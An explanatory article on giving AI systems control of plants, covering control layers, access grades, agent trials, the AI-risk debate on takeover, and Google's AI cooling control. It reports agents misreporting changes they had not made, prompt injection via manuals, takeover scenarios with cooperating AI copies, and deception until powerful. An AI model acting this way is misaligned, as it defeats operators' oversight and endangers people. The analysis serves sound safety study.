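# Would People Give AI Systems Control of Factories, Power Plants and Robots?

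## How a plant is controlled and what it means to give an AI access

Factories, power stations, waterworks and large buildings run on operational technology, which means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. Some firms have begun to connect AI systems to this equipment, either to give advice or to adjust it directly. How much control firms give these systems matters to a dispute about AI risk. Some arguments assume that AI systems will control a great deal of physical equipment, so that a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend) could use factories, power plants and robots. Sceptics answer that people need not hand the equipment over, and would not. Who is right depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society after its invention.

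A computer program does physical harm only through something that acts on its output, whether that is a valve or a person reading a screen. *Software system safety*, a review with recommendations for NASA, states that "software itself is not hazardous" and that hazards arise where software meets hardware. NASA counts software as safety-critical if, among other things, it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition. This can include a program that only gives advice, if a hazard analysis links the program to such a condition. Giving an AI access means connecting its output to something that moves, and connections vary a lot in how much of that output they let through.

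### The layers of a plant

In a chemical works, for example, the contents of a steel vessel may have to stay at 180 °C. Hot oil runs through a jacket around the vessel, and a valve controls its flow. The lowest layer of the plant consists of sensors and actuators, which are the parts that move something. Here the sensor is a thermometer in the liquid, and the actuator is the oil valve.

One layer up is the controller, a device or program that reads sensors and adjusts equipment. The common factory type is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. An engineer gives it a set point, the target value it tries to hold, and a rule for getting there. A widely used rule is proportional-integral control:

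valve opening = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt

Here e is the set point minus the measured temperature, and K_p and K_i are constants that the engineer tunes. The K_p term responds to the current gap. The K_i term grows as long as the gap persists, so the vessel settles at 180 °C rather than 178 °C. If the thermometer reads 176 °C, the controller opens the valve further and then takes another reading.

This is closed-loop control, in which the system reads sensors and acts on equipment without a person approving each action. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such loops and notes that people may be unable to meet the timing reliably. So a machine already controls the vessel before any AI is added. The open questions are which kind of machine controls it and how much else that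 machine may change.

In the control room, operators watch the temperature on screens and change set points, and they can switch the loop to manual and move the valve themselves. Software at this level also coordinates many loops at once, for instance by calculating the most profitable combination of temperatures and flows and passing the set points down. All of this relies on the plant behaving roughly as its designers expected. When a valve sticks or the feed changes, an alarm sounds (say at 195 °C) and people take over, as Alhazmi (2026) explains in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. Manual operation is also the fallback when computers fail. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security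 as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

Alongside these layers, a plant has a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. The vessel has a second thermometer, small computer and valve for this purpose, and the valve cuts off the oil at 210 °C. Engineers assign each such function a safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how rarely it may fail. According to NIST, designers used to keep the safety system physically and electronically separate from everything else, but some modern products let it exchange data with the ordinary controls or put both in one device. The combined products still have to meet the same safety standard, but an intruder or an AI in the control half of such a device is closer to the safety half than it would be in an older plant. Alhazmi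 points out that a shutdown also loses production and requires the plant to stop and restart, which is when safety incidents are concentrated.

The top layer is the business network, which holds orders, stock, accounts and maintenance records. NIST recommends separating it from the control network with firewalls, or with gateways that let data leave the control network but not enter it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, numbers the layers from 0 for field devices to 5 for the business side. According to the document, at the end of 2025 predictive machine learning was typically used in layers 0 to 3, and large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, in layers 4 and 5.

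### Grades of access

Five grades cover the range between a program that only watches the vessel and one that runs the whole site.

| Grade of access | What the AI may do | What happens before the vessel is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Read temperatures, flows and records, and recommend a change | A person decides, and makes the change |
| Proposing for approval | Prepare a change, such as 180 to 184 °C, ready to send | A person approves it |
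| Writing set points within limits | Choose any set point from 170 to 190 °C, in small steps | A fixed program checks the number |
| Programming | Write or change the controller's program | The controller loads the program and runs it |
| Directing the site | Instruct robots, assign work to staff, order materials | Robots, staff and suppliers carry out the instructions |

Engineers say an AI is in advisory mode when it only gives advice. Write access is permission to change set points, programs or equipment states, not only to read data. An AI whose proposals need approval can make these changes only after a person approves them.

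An AI that only gives advice can still cause damage. Suppose it concludes that the thermometer reads ten degrees too high, and recommends a set point of 190 °C to compensate. If the thermometer was right, following this advice overheats the batch. CISA warns that AI can fabricate plausible but false data, and that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also warns that false alarms can distract operators, and that operators may rely on the AI so heavily that they miss whatever it misses. But the operator can check another gauge, and if the temperature keeps rising, the alarm sounds at 195 °C and the shutdown acts at 210 °C. If the data leave the plant through a one-way link, which CISA favours for data bound for business networks, the AI can affect the valve only by persuading someone to adjust it.

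Approval looks much the same to the operator, who presses a button instead of typing a number. The technical change is larger, because the AI now has a path to the controller, blocked only by a single confirmation. The AI can propose a change to the wrong vessel or give a convincing but false justification. NIST's list of possible incidents includes inaccurate information that leads operators to take inappropriate actions. If a hurried operator approves an error that a careful one would catch, the alarm and the shutdown are still in place.

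Once the AI writes set points itself, a program does the routine checking. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, put such a check on a real plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber, and let language-model agents write to the plant. The same fixed code checked every command. It tested whether the set point was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change broke limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, or waiting time. The agents knew that their goal was to raise either the dew point of the air leaving the chamber or the chamber's temperature. They did not know which set point they were allowed to use, and learned it from having commands refused.

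The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The check refused 25 of the 61 commands it received: 15 named a set point outside the permission, 9 exceeded the cumulative limit and 1 was too large a step. An agent can send such commands without bad intent. The agents most often tried to change the chilled-water temperature without permission, and the plant's documentation advises adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature. Still, without the check, the refused commands would have gone to the controller. The agents' reports could not replace the log, because in at least four runs they reported changes they had not made. In one of those runs, an agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, four of them with confirming readings.

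Limits like these catch a single bad value, but a harmful sequence of individually acceptable values is harder to catch. Alhazmi had general-purpose reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering) handle disturbances in a simulated chemical plant. A model could move set points within limits, switch on protective functions pre-built by engineers, run approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it could not operate the valves directly. The main model kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 test episodes, compared with 24 for the basic controls alone. Across four model configurations, 3 of 156 episodes ended in an automatic trip, even though every action the model took in them had passed the checker. In one of the three, the model responded to a disturbance that would have passed by itself, and its permitted actions drained a vessel.

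On the heated vessel, the equivalent would be a series of small, permitted rises to 190 °C on a thermometer that has drifted and now reads 15 degrees low. Every number is within the rules, but the liquid is at 205 °C. The alarm stays silent because it depends on the same thermometer. The only protection left is the second thermometer, which would trigger a shutdown if the liquid got five degrees hotter.

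Permission to change control programs can let an AI change the limits too, because they are often written into those programs. An AI that can edit the controller can, even by mistake, raise the 190 °C ceiling, delete the alarm, or set K_p so high that the temperature swings instead of settling. *AI Control Scientist* (2026), which presents a system that turns plain-language requirements into control strategies, explains that control code is hard to write because it must also obey physical laws, keep the loop stable and respect safety constraints, while ordinary software mostly has to run and give the right outputs. A flaw may also go unnoticed until a cold start or a power dip makes the faulty lines run. The defences are simulation, review by an engineer, and the key switch on the controller, which NIST advises leaving in the "Run" position except while someone is actively programming. The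 shutdown at 210 °C has its own program, so it is protected from these changes unless the AI can edit that program too.

An AI that directs robots, staff and purchases can make the vessel dangerous without touching its controls. The automatic shutdown covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and the AI can introduce new ones. It could order a cheaper feedstock that starts to decompose at 200 °C, so that a shutdown at 210 °C comes too late. It could send a technician to disconnect the second thermometer for maintenance and have a robot load the vessel the same afternoon. Each instruction might look ordinary to whoever receives it. Stopping the AI would depend on separate checks by people across the site, such as a buyer who queries the order, a chemist who reviews the change of material, or a technician who won't disable a safety device without a signed permit.

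### Narrow learned controllers and general-purpose AI agents

In these arguments, "AI" refers to two quite different kinds of system. One is a narrow learned controller, a machine-learning system trained to operate one process, with no wider abilities. Alhazmi's examples include controllers that shape the plasma in experimental fusion reactors and others that steer high-altitude balloons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, describes a simpler one that defends industrial networks. It trained on 14 days of traffic, reads six counts of network packets, and decides whether to reboot a live process. The article calls this system an agent, so that word alone does little to show which kind of AI is meant.

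A general-purpose AI agent uses a broad AI model to plan and carry out many kinds of task through software tools. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes several advantages of using such a model in a plant. Operators can state their aims in plain language, and the model can read sensor data alongside tables and manuals, consult simulators, and adopt a new procedure without anyone rewriting the control algorithm. But because text in a manual can change what the model does, an attacker can redirect it by inserting a sentence into the manual. This is called prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the risks specific to AI systems. An attacker might fool the packet-counting system with false traffic, but could not use that traffic to give it a different task.

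A narrow controller is safe largely because it can do so little. A system trained only on the vessel can request the wrong temperature, but it cannot email the maintenance team, rewrite its own limits or file a false report. Years of good service from it are therefore weak evidence about how a system with those abilities would behave. General-purpose agents can reach systems that no narrow controller can. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports an isolated laboratory test in which they got from a network's perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

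The false reports in Joo and Kim's runs also don't show how a narrow controller would fail, because they came from models that write prose about their own actions, and a narrow controller writes none. Its typical fault is a gradual loss of accuracy as production changes and the incoming data stop resembling the training data.

A narrow controller learns its own process, while language models learn mostly from general-purpose data rather than industrial control data, according to *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026). Somebody therefore has to supply the knowledge of a particular plant. Joo and Kim measured the effect of doing so on nine tasks drawn from their plant's records. Giving the models a description of the plant's sensors, connections and known faults raised the rate at which they avoided the most tempting mistake from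 about 60% to 80%, mainly because of gains on tasks whose answers the description stated. When lessons from past incidents were in a journal that the models had to search themselves, the models used the search tool in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.

Speed also limits what a language model can control. In Alhazmi's simulation, the ordinary controllers acted every 36 seconds. The language model ran when an alarm went off or at a check every two hours, and its decisions took effect three minutes later. That is far too slow to hold a valve in position but fast enough to choose set points, which is what the recent tests have used such models for.

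Those tests are few. The physical experiments in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) used laboratory-scale equipment with slow dynamics. Joo and Kim's test a year later used commercial machinery in daily use, but it consisted of 14 runs on one plant at a research institute. Alhazmi's result comes from a simulation in which a fixed table of rules kept the plant within its limits as well as the model did. The model was better at diagnosis, identifying the cause in all 15 dangerous cases, while the table identified it in 2.

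Some evidence about narrow controllers also applies to general-purpose agents. A firm that lets a narrow controller write set points has already accepted closed-loop control by a learned system, and has probably built the data links and limits that a general-purpose agent would need. The shutdown at 210 °C protects against either in the same way. Engineers can also restrict a general-purpose agent's interface until, from the plant's side, the agent resembles a narrow controller. Alhazmi's models, for example, could choose only from twelve diagnoses and five kinds of action. This resemblance comes from the interface, not the model, so it ends if the same model gets a login to the business network.

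## The dispute over whether people would grant access

Writers on AI risk often confuse the question of whether people would give a general-purpose agent that login, or write access to the plant itself, with the question of whether they should. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect people to connect AI to nearly everything and think the result would be fatal. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks people should keep AI away from power plants and weapons, but isn't sure they will. Both questions matter less if a very capable AI could get control of equipment even after people had refused it access.

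The dispute concerns general-purpose agents, mostly ones more capable than any that exist today, rather than narrow learned controllers.

### Who starts with the resources

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would take over the world and kill everyone. Lee reviewed the book in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He divides their case into three claims: people are on course to build AI with superhuman intelligence, such systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure they use it well. Sceptics outside the AI industry mostly doubt that superhuman AI is coming soon, while people in the industry mostly argue about whether it will behave well. Lee thinks the claim about physical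 power is the weakest.

His own argument is that changing the physical world takes equipment, materials and experience as well as intelligence. Governments and large companies already have these things and won't want to give them up. They can also ask other AIs for advice. He concludes that an AI that turned against people would start at a large disadvantage, and that people could keep control.

Lee uses the book's reasoning against its conclusion when he argues that an AI would need experience. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers grow AI systems by training them and can't predict the result, much as nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail from the rules of evolution. Lee agrees, and thinks that living organisms, battles and elections are just as unpredictable, for an AI as well as for people. An AI that designed a new organism would still have to test it, which takes time and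 a laboratory.

He contrasts the unequal resources of the real world with chess, where both players begin with the same pieces and a small difference in skill can decide the game. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped Britain read German messages, but none of them gained much political power. Only a government could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages, so Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge. The comparison is weaker because none of these scientists was trying to take over.

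Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already argued that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes only an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained it could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, according to an estimate that builds on a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies. Karnofsky concludes that if the copies worked together against people, they could win by numbers and resources alone. He assumes this hostility and discusses the reasons for it in other posts.

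Lee replied to Karnofsky in the comments on his own 2023 essay in Understanding AI. He considered an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, trying to build an army. Lee argued that it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would also have to hire people, who would work out what they were building, and some of them would report it. On a remote island, it would have to build ports and airports first. Small hidden workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee expects that somebody would notice and stop the AI, though he admits that a superintelligence might think of something he can't.

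Lee's argument deals with an AI that has to build its army from nothing. Karnofsky expects by default that people will do most of that work for it, because it is profitable. Companies will use AI throughout the economy, perhaps to run large numbers of cars and robots, and militaries will perhaps use it to fly drones. The AIs will mostly behave well, so people will keep giving them more to do. He thinks AIs that already operate enough military equipment could defend a piece of territory fairly easily. Permits and suspicious recruits are no obstacle to an AI that somebody has put in charge of an existing factory. Lee's argument therefore holds only if people don't give AIs too much control in the meantime.

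Karnofsky doesn't think a handover is strictly necessary. He writes that the situation might be even more dangerous if people were slow to create AIs, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for server space.

Lee illustrates his point about advisers with chess. Someone who plays against an AI can win about half the time by running a second copy of it and following its moves. He likewise expects rival companies to match any leading model within months, and people to adapt copies of it for their own defence, so the contest would be between the best AI and people advised by the second-best. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help if they share aims that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate, because the advisers would then be on the other side. Whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity is one of three questions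 that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, according to a review of their book in Lawfare.

### Whether people would connect it

Yudkowsky and Soares take up the prediction directly in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of their book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It. Their answer is "They won't", for these reasons:

1. An AI that can't affect the world is safe but useless, and its developers want it to have large effects.
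2. Access makes money in the short term. An AI that can read email and use the web earns more than one that can't.
3. A company that held its AI back would lose out to a more reckless one.
4. So, unless something changes radically, people will build AI deeply into the world economy.

Those who think people would grant access recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics said nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Since then, AI companies have connected their models to the internet and let them run code, and Microsoft and Apple have promoted AI with access to a user's email, photos and calendar. This is good evidence against the old prediction, but weaker evidence that people would give AI control of factories and power plants, where the owner decides and a mistake can wreck equipment or injure someone.

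In The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025), Soares expects that some people would "gleefully" give AI the tools to kill us, and the article mentions Elon Musk's wish to build billions of robots and connect them to the internet. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told the magazine that people can do "pathetically little" with robots, and that anyone with a killer robot behind them could shut the door. He also said that deploying robots takes much longer than anyone imagines, as with the self-driving cars that were "going to be everywhere by 2020", so people would have time to stop a malevolent AI. Because Brooks is talking about what robots can do and how quickly they spread, Soares may still be right that people would willingly give AI control of them. Musk can want to connect the robots long before anyone can build them. Cotra and Lee have forecast when AI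 could run factories, mines and robots without human labour, a prospect that Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people will grant AI access slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, whose benefits took decades to show up in factories. Their premise is that AI helps or harms people when they deploy it, not when they invent it. Where errors have serious consequences, organisations adopt new methods slowly, partly because nobody can test a complex model for every condition it will meet and partly because regulators impose strict rules. An organisation will also want to see a system perform reliably on less critical work before trusting it with consequential decisions. They conclude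 that an AI that misread its instructions would fail these earlier tests, long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly about software that makes decisions about people. They compiled about 50 such uses, including predicting crime and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool from the software company Epic was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was in effect learning from the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Plants may be less cautious than these examples suggest, since the guidance from CISA and its partners describes predictive machine learning as typical of a plant's lower layers.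 But Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to narrow tools. They point out that in a nuclear reactor, tightly limited automation does the high-speed work while people keep control of the reactor as a whole.

To show how the early tests would work, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. One objection is that a misaligned AI might behave well until it had enough power, as the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, and expect developers to keep up with it by using AI to detect deception and by examining their models' internal workings. Their argument depends heavily on developers catching deception, because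 a trial period screens out only the systems that misbehave during the trial.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly. The group says they look only at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. Its example is the social network X, which released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. After the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

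The group's other premise is that staff adopt general-purpose AI without waiting for their institutions. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to bring in a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

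Narayanan and Kapoor answered later in 2025 in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. They say the number of users reveals little about what people use AI for, how long they use it or how risky the use is. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use sensible, since unreliable AI can still catch mistakes. Malpractice liability and professional codes discourage doctors from going further. The 12% doesn't refute the 76%, because the surveys asked different questions.

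The key question for a plant is how much access an employee can give an AI without anyone else's help. A plant operator can get advice from a chatbot, as a doctor can, by typing the alarms into a phone, even if company policy forbids it. Write access is harder to arrange quietly because the AI needs a data link and an account on the control system, which other people manage. Programming is an exception, because an engineer who already has permission to edit a controller can load AI-written code without telling anyone.

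The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where adoption means building robots and refitting factories. It doesn't think these are insurmountable, partly because AI could help with the engineering and paperwork. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are the AI companies themselves, governments and militaries. It expects the companies to use their own models to build a superintelligence, which could then influence officials to cut red tape. Slow adoption in chemical plants would therefore do little to refute the scenario. The two sides hardly engage with each other on military adoption, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

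### What competition does to caution

Yudkowsky and Soares expect caution to fail because a more reckless rival will win. Narayanan and Kapoor also take this possibility seriously. They define an arms race as competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, so that the safer ones lose. They write that similar races between companies have been extremely common, and list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. They argue that companies cut safety when others bear the consequences, and that the race ends once regulation makes the companies bear them.

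Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause these outcomes. Social media is their counterexample. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is very hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Industrial plants look more like cars in this respect, since investigators can usually trace an explosion to a particular plant and find its cause.

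They see less reason for a race between countries, because the accidents that result from lax rules happen mostly at home. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race. A government might still accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win worldwide, but in early 2025 they saw no sign of that.

They name two other ways ordinary incentives to prevent accidents could fail. A company might be so large that the damage would be done before the market punished it, for example if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. Or an AI might escape from an obscure user and copy itself, which they treat as a speculative misalignment risk.

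Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that human approval has limits. If a person has to approve every action, they write, automation loses most of its benefit, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about keeping an AI in a box, but Narayanan and Kapoor think other kinds of control can work.

### Whether refusing access would be enough

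Suppose a company does keep its AI in a box and lets it talk to only one person, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Alice. The company wants technology that no human could invent, so Alice has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand. They argue that the AI can then act in the physical world through her. It doesn't need to trick her, because a channel that can carry enough information to deliver the technology can also deliver something harmful.

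They do think a sufficiently smart AI could also trick the shift supervisor. Yudkowsky tested the idea by playing the AI in a private online chat, against people whose task was to keep him locked up. According to The Spectator, at least two of them let him out. In the bet he describes in the supplement, the other player risked $20. This is some evidence about persuasion, but not much about how a supervisor would act if she could lose a plant.

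Alice is also in a different position from an ordinary operator, because she can't check a machine that no human could have designed. An operator who gets a recommendation to raise the heated vessel to 190 °C understands the step and can check another gauge. The argument is strong for a firm that wants its AI to invent things, but much weaker for one that wants help running a process its engineers already understand.

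A reader of Lee's 2023 essay suggested that an AI could gain control without any new inventions. Staff in an Amazon warehouse already pack whatever the software tells them to pack, so an AI that took over the software could send any product anywhere without their noticing. Another AI could misdirect traffic through Google Maps. In terms of the five grades, software at these companies already directs the site. Someone, apparently Lee, replied that these were good examples but that he had trouble seeing how to get from traffic jams and consumer drones to taking over the world.

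Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act as people intend. Plants already use many of the methods they propose. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitoring can alert a person when something unexpected happens. Fail-safes put equipment into a safe state after a fault, as the vessel's shutdown does at 210 °C. Under the security principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access it needs for its task. The fixed code in Joo and Kim's experiment applied this principle by refusing set points outside an agent's permission. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of control doesn't even seem particularly hard.

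They believe this because they don't expect AI to become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. The AI Futures Project expects that it will. It agrees that these controls are useful early on and can buy time, but doubts that they would hold against a superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password is enough against ordinary criminals, but nothing you do will help against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the group thinks people will have to worry about AI's loyalty too. Joo and Kim's runs can't settle whether the controls would hold, because their agents were trying to finish a task, not to defeat the check.

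### Whether people should grant it

In his 2023 essay, Lee recommended that computers controlling physical infrastructure, such as power plants and pipelines, have no direct connection to the internet. He quotes this recommendation in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (2024), another article in Understanding AI. Lee cites Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, who wants an "air gap" for safety-critical systems, meaning a physically separate network controlled by workers on site. Lee also says militaries should make sure that human operators keep control of drones and other weapons. He adds that these precautions would also help against terrorists and foreign governments.

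An air gap is stricter than the firewalls NIST recommends. It would shut out any AI model that runs in a distant data centre, but not one that runs on a computer inside the plant. Protection against a model inside the plant would have to come from the other half of the rule, which leaves the workers in control.

In the comments at Understanding AI, a commenter who appears to be Lee accepts that if people put AI in charge of everything, they would be in trouble if it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI out of control of weapons and key infrastructure rather than trying to prevent hostile AI from existing. But he concedes that perhaps "we collectively won't have the foresight and discipline" to do this. Lee's optimism about human control therefore depends on a rule that people may not follow.

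Readers raised two objections to rules of this sort. One was that keeping people in charge of the physical world would sacrifice a lot of productivity, and that alignment would sacrifice less if researchers could make it work. How much a firm would lose depends on what the rule forbids. An air-gapped plant can still use narrow controllers and take advice from a model on its own computers, but it can't be operated remotely or use any service that needs a live connection.

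One reader proposed a similar rule for robots, under which repair robots would take orders only from an operator on site, who could look after up to ten of them. Another objected that this would be hard to enforce, because the rule would have to hold worldwide, people would profit by breaking it, and nobody can easily see whether a robot has a wireless connection. This reader preferred to ban robots with human-level dexterity, which are easier to recognise, and accepted that the economic cost would be huge. A hidden modem in a plant would be as hard to spot as a robot's wireless connection. But worldwide enforcement matters most where a few violators could endanger everybody, as with weapons or very large numbers of robots, while a single waterworks that breaks the rule mainly endangers its own town.

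The two main camps agreed about what people should do with the AI systems of late 2025. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement published on 12 November 2025. Its signatories, who include three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, all believe that current AIs "should not be allowed to have autonomous control over critical ...". They give extreme examples: data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. They don't define a critical system or say whether an ordinary factory is one, and "autonomous" leaves room for AI that advises or proposes changes for approval. They also say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and shouldn't give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

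*AI 2027* says in a footnote that it may make sense to give later AI systems important responsibilities once somebody has rigorously shown that they are aligned or under adequate control, but that nobody is close to that level of assurance. On this view, the ban could end if there were enough evidence of alignment or control.

The statement also narrows the disagreement about what people will do. Kapoor and colleagues define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them. Both camps expect that until strong AGI arrives, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as firms become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the equipment and routines to use them. Both think AI may still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives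 and comes into use within a decade. The two camps still disagree mostly about how soon it will arrive and how fast people would hand tasks over to it.

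## How AI systems came to operate running plants

Both camps expect firms to hand over tasks as they become convinced that AI systems are reliable. Some plant owners have already handed tasks to narrow learned controllers, usually in four steps. On the heated vessel, engineers would first train the system on the plant's past records or on a simulator, a program that imitates the plant. They would then run it beside the operators with its output disconnected, and compare its choices with theirs. Next, it would suggest set points, which the operators would type in if they agreed. Finally, the engineers would connect its output to the controls, within limits, and keep a switch that returns the vessel to its ordinary controller.

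A mistake on a simulator does no damage, but the simulator may be wrong about the plant. Running the system alongside the operators, without giving it control, exposes some of the simulator's errors, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to choices the operators didn't make. Having the system advise the operators can reveal some of those responses, because the operators try some of its suggestions on real equipment. In practice, projects combine or skip steps depending on what data they have and how serious a mistake would be.

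### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the equipment that cools Google's data centres. Its neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid changes that would take a data centre outside its limits. Google found that machine learning consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*.

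The operators suggested giving the system direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned useful habits from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether they could get the savings without making the changes by hand. By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

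Every five minutes, a program in Google's cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the program chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. It sent this choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

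That double check was one of eight safeguards. The program also discarded any action whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. If monitoring software detected a broken constraint, it gradually moved the cooling to a neutral state. The cloud program and the site stayed in constant contact. Operators could overrule the AI or end AI control, and the rules that had run the cooling before would take over. Google's engineers also kept the program within a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, which reduced the savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

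Google measured the result in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. Compared with the period before AI control, the improvement was 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. With a 30% improvement, a site that had needed 0.60 kilowatts per ton would need about 0.42. This measure accounts for changes in the amount of cooling, but a comparison with the past can't fully separate the program's effect from those of a mild winter or better equipment. The figures also come from the company that built the system.

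Google had an easier decision than most plant owners. It owned the AI, the building and the servers, so it didn't have to trust an outside supplier, and a failure would mostly have cost it money and interrupted its services.

### Two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google next worked with Trane, which supplies control systems for buildings, on sites owned by others. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward from their results. Here, the less energy the cooling plant used, the higher the reward.

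Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they started by training neural networks on less than a year of records from each building's existing controls. Those controls followed fixed rules, so many of the settings never changed, and the records contained little information about what other settings would do. The networks could predict the records well without using the settings, which made them useless for choosing settings. The team discovered the problem by testing the networks on questions with known answers, such as how energy use should change if the chilled water were half a degree warmer.

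The program therefore had to learn much of its job while it ran the building. Every five minutes it read about 50 measurements and considered some 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities for each combination. The networks had the same design but different random starting points, so the spread of their answers gave a rough measure of uncertainty. The program rejected a combination if, for any of the 24 quantities,

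μ_c + α · σ_c > u

Here μ_c is the average prediction, σ_c is the spread, u is the limit and α sets how cautious the program is. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 10 °C, the networks predict 9.6 °C with a spread of 0.3, and α is 2. The sum is 10.2, so the program rejects the combination even though the prediction itself is within the limit. From the remaining combinations it usually chose the one with the lowest value of

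μ_E + α · σ_E

where μ_E and σ_E are the average and the spread for energy use. Now and then it picked a combination partly because the networks were unsure about it, in order to learn what would happen. The team retrained the networks every day on the results.

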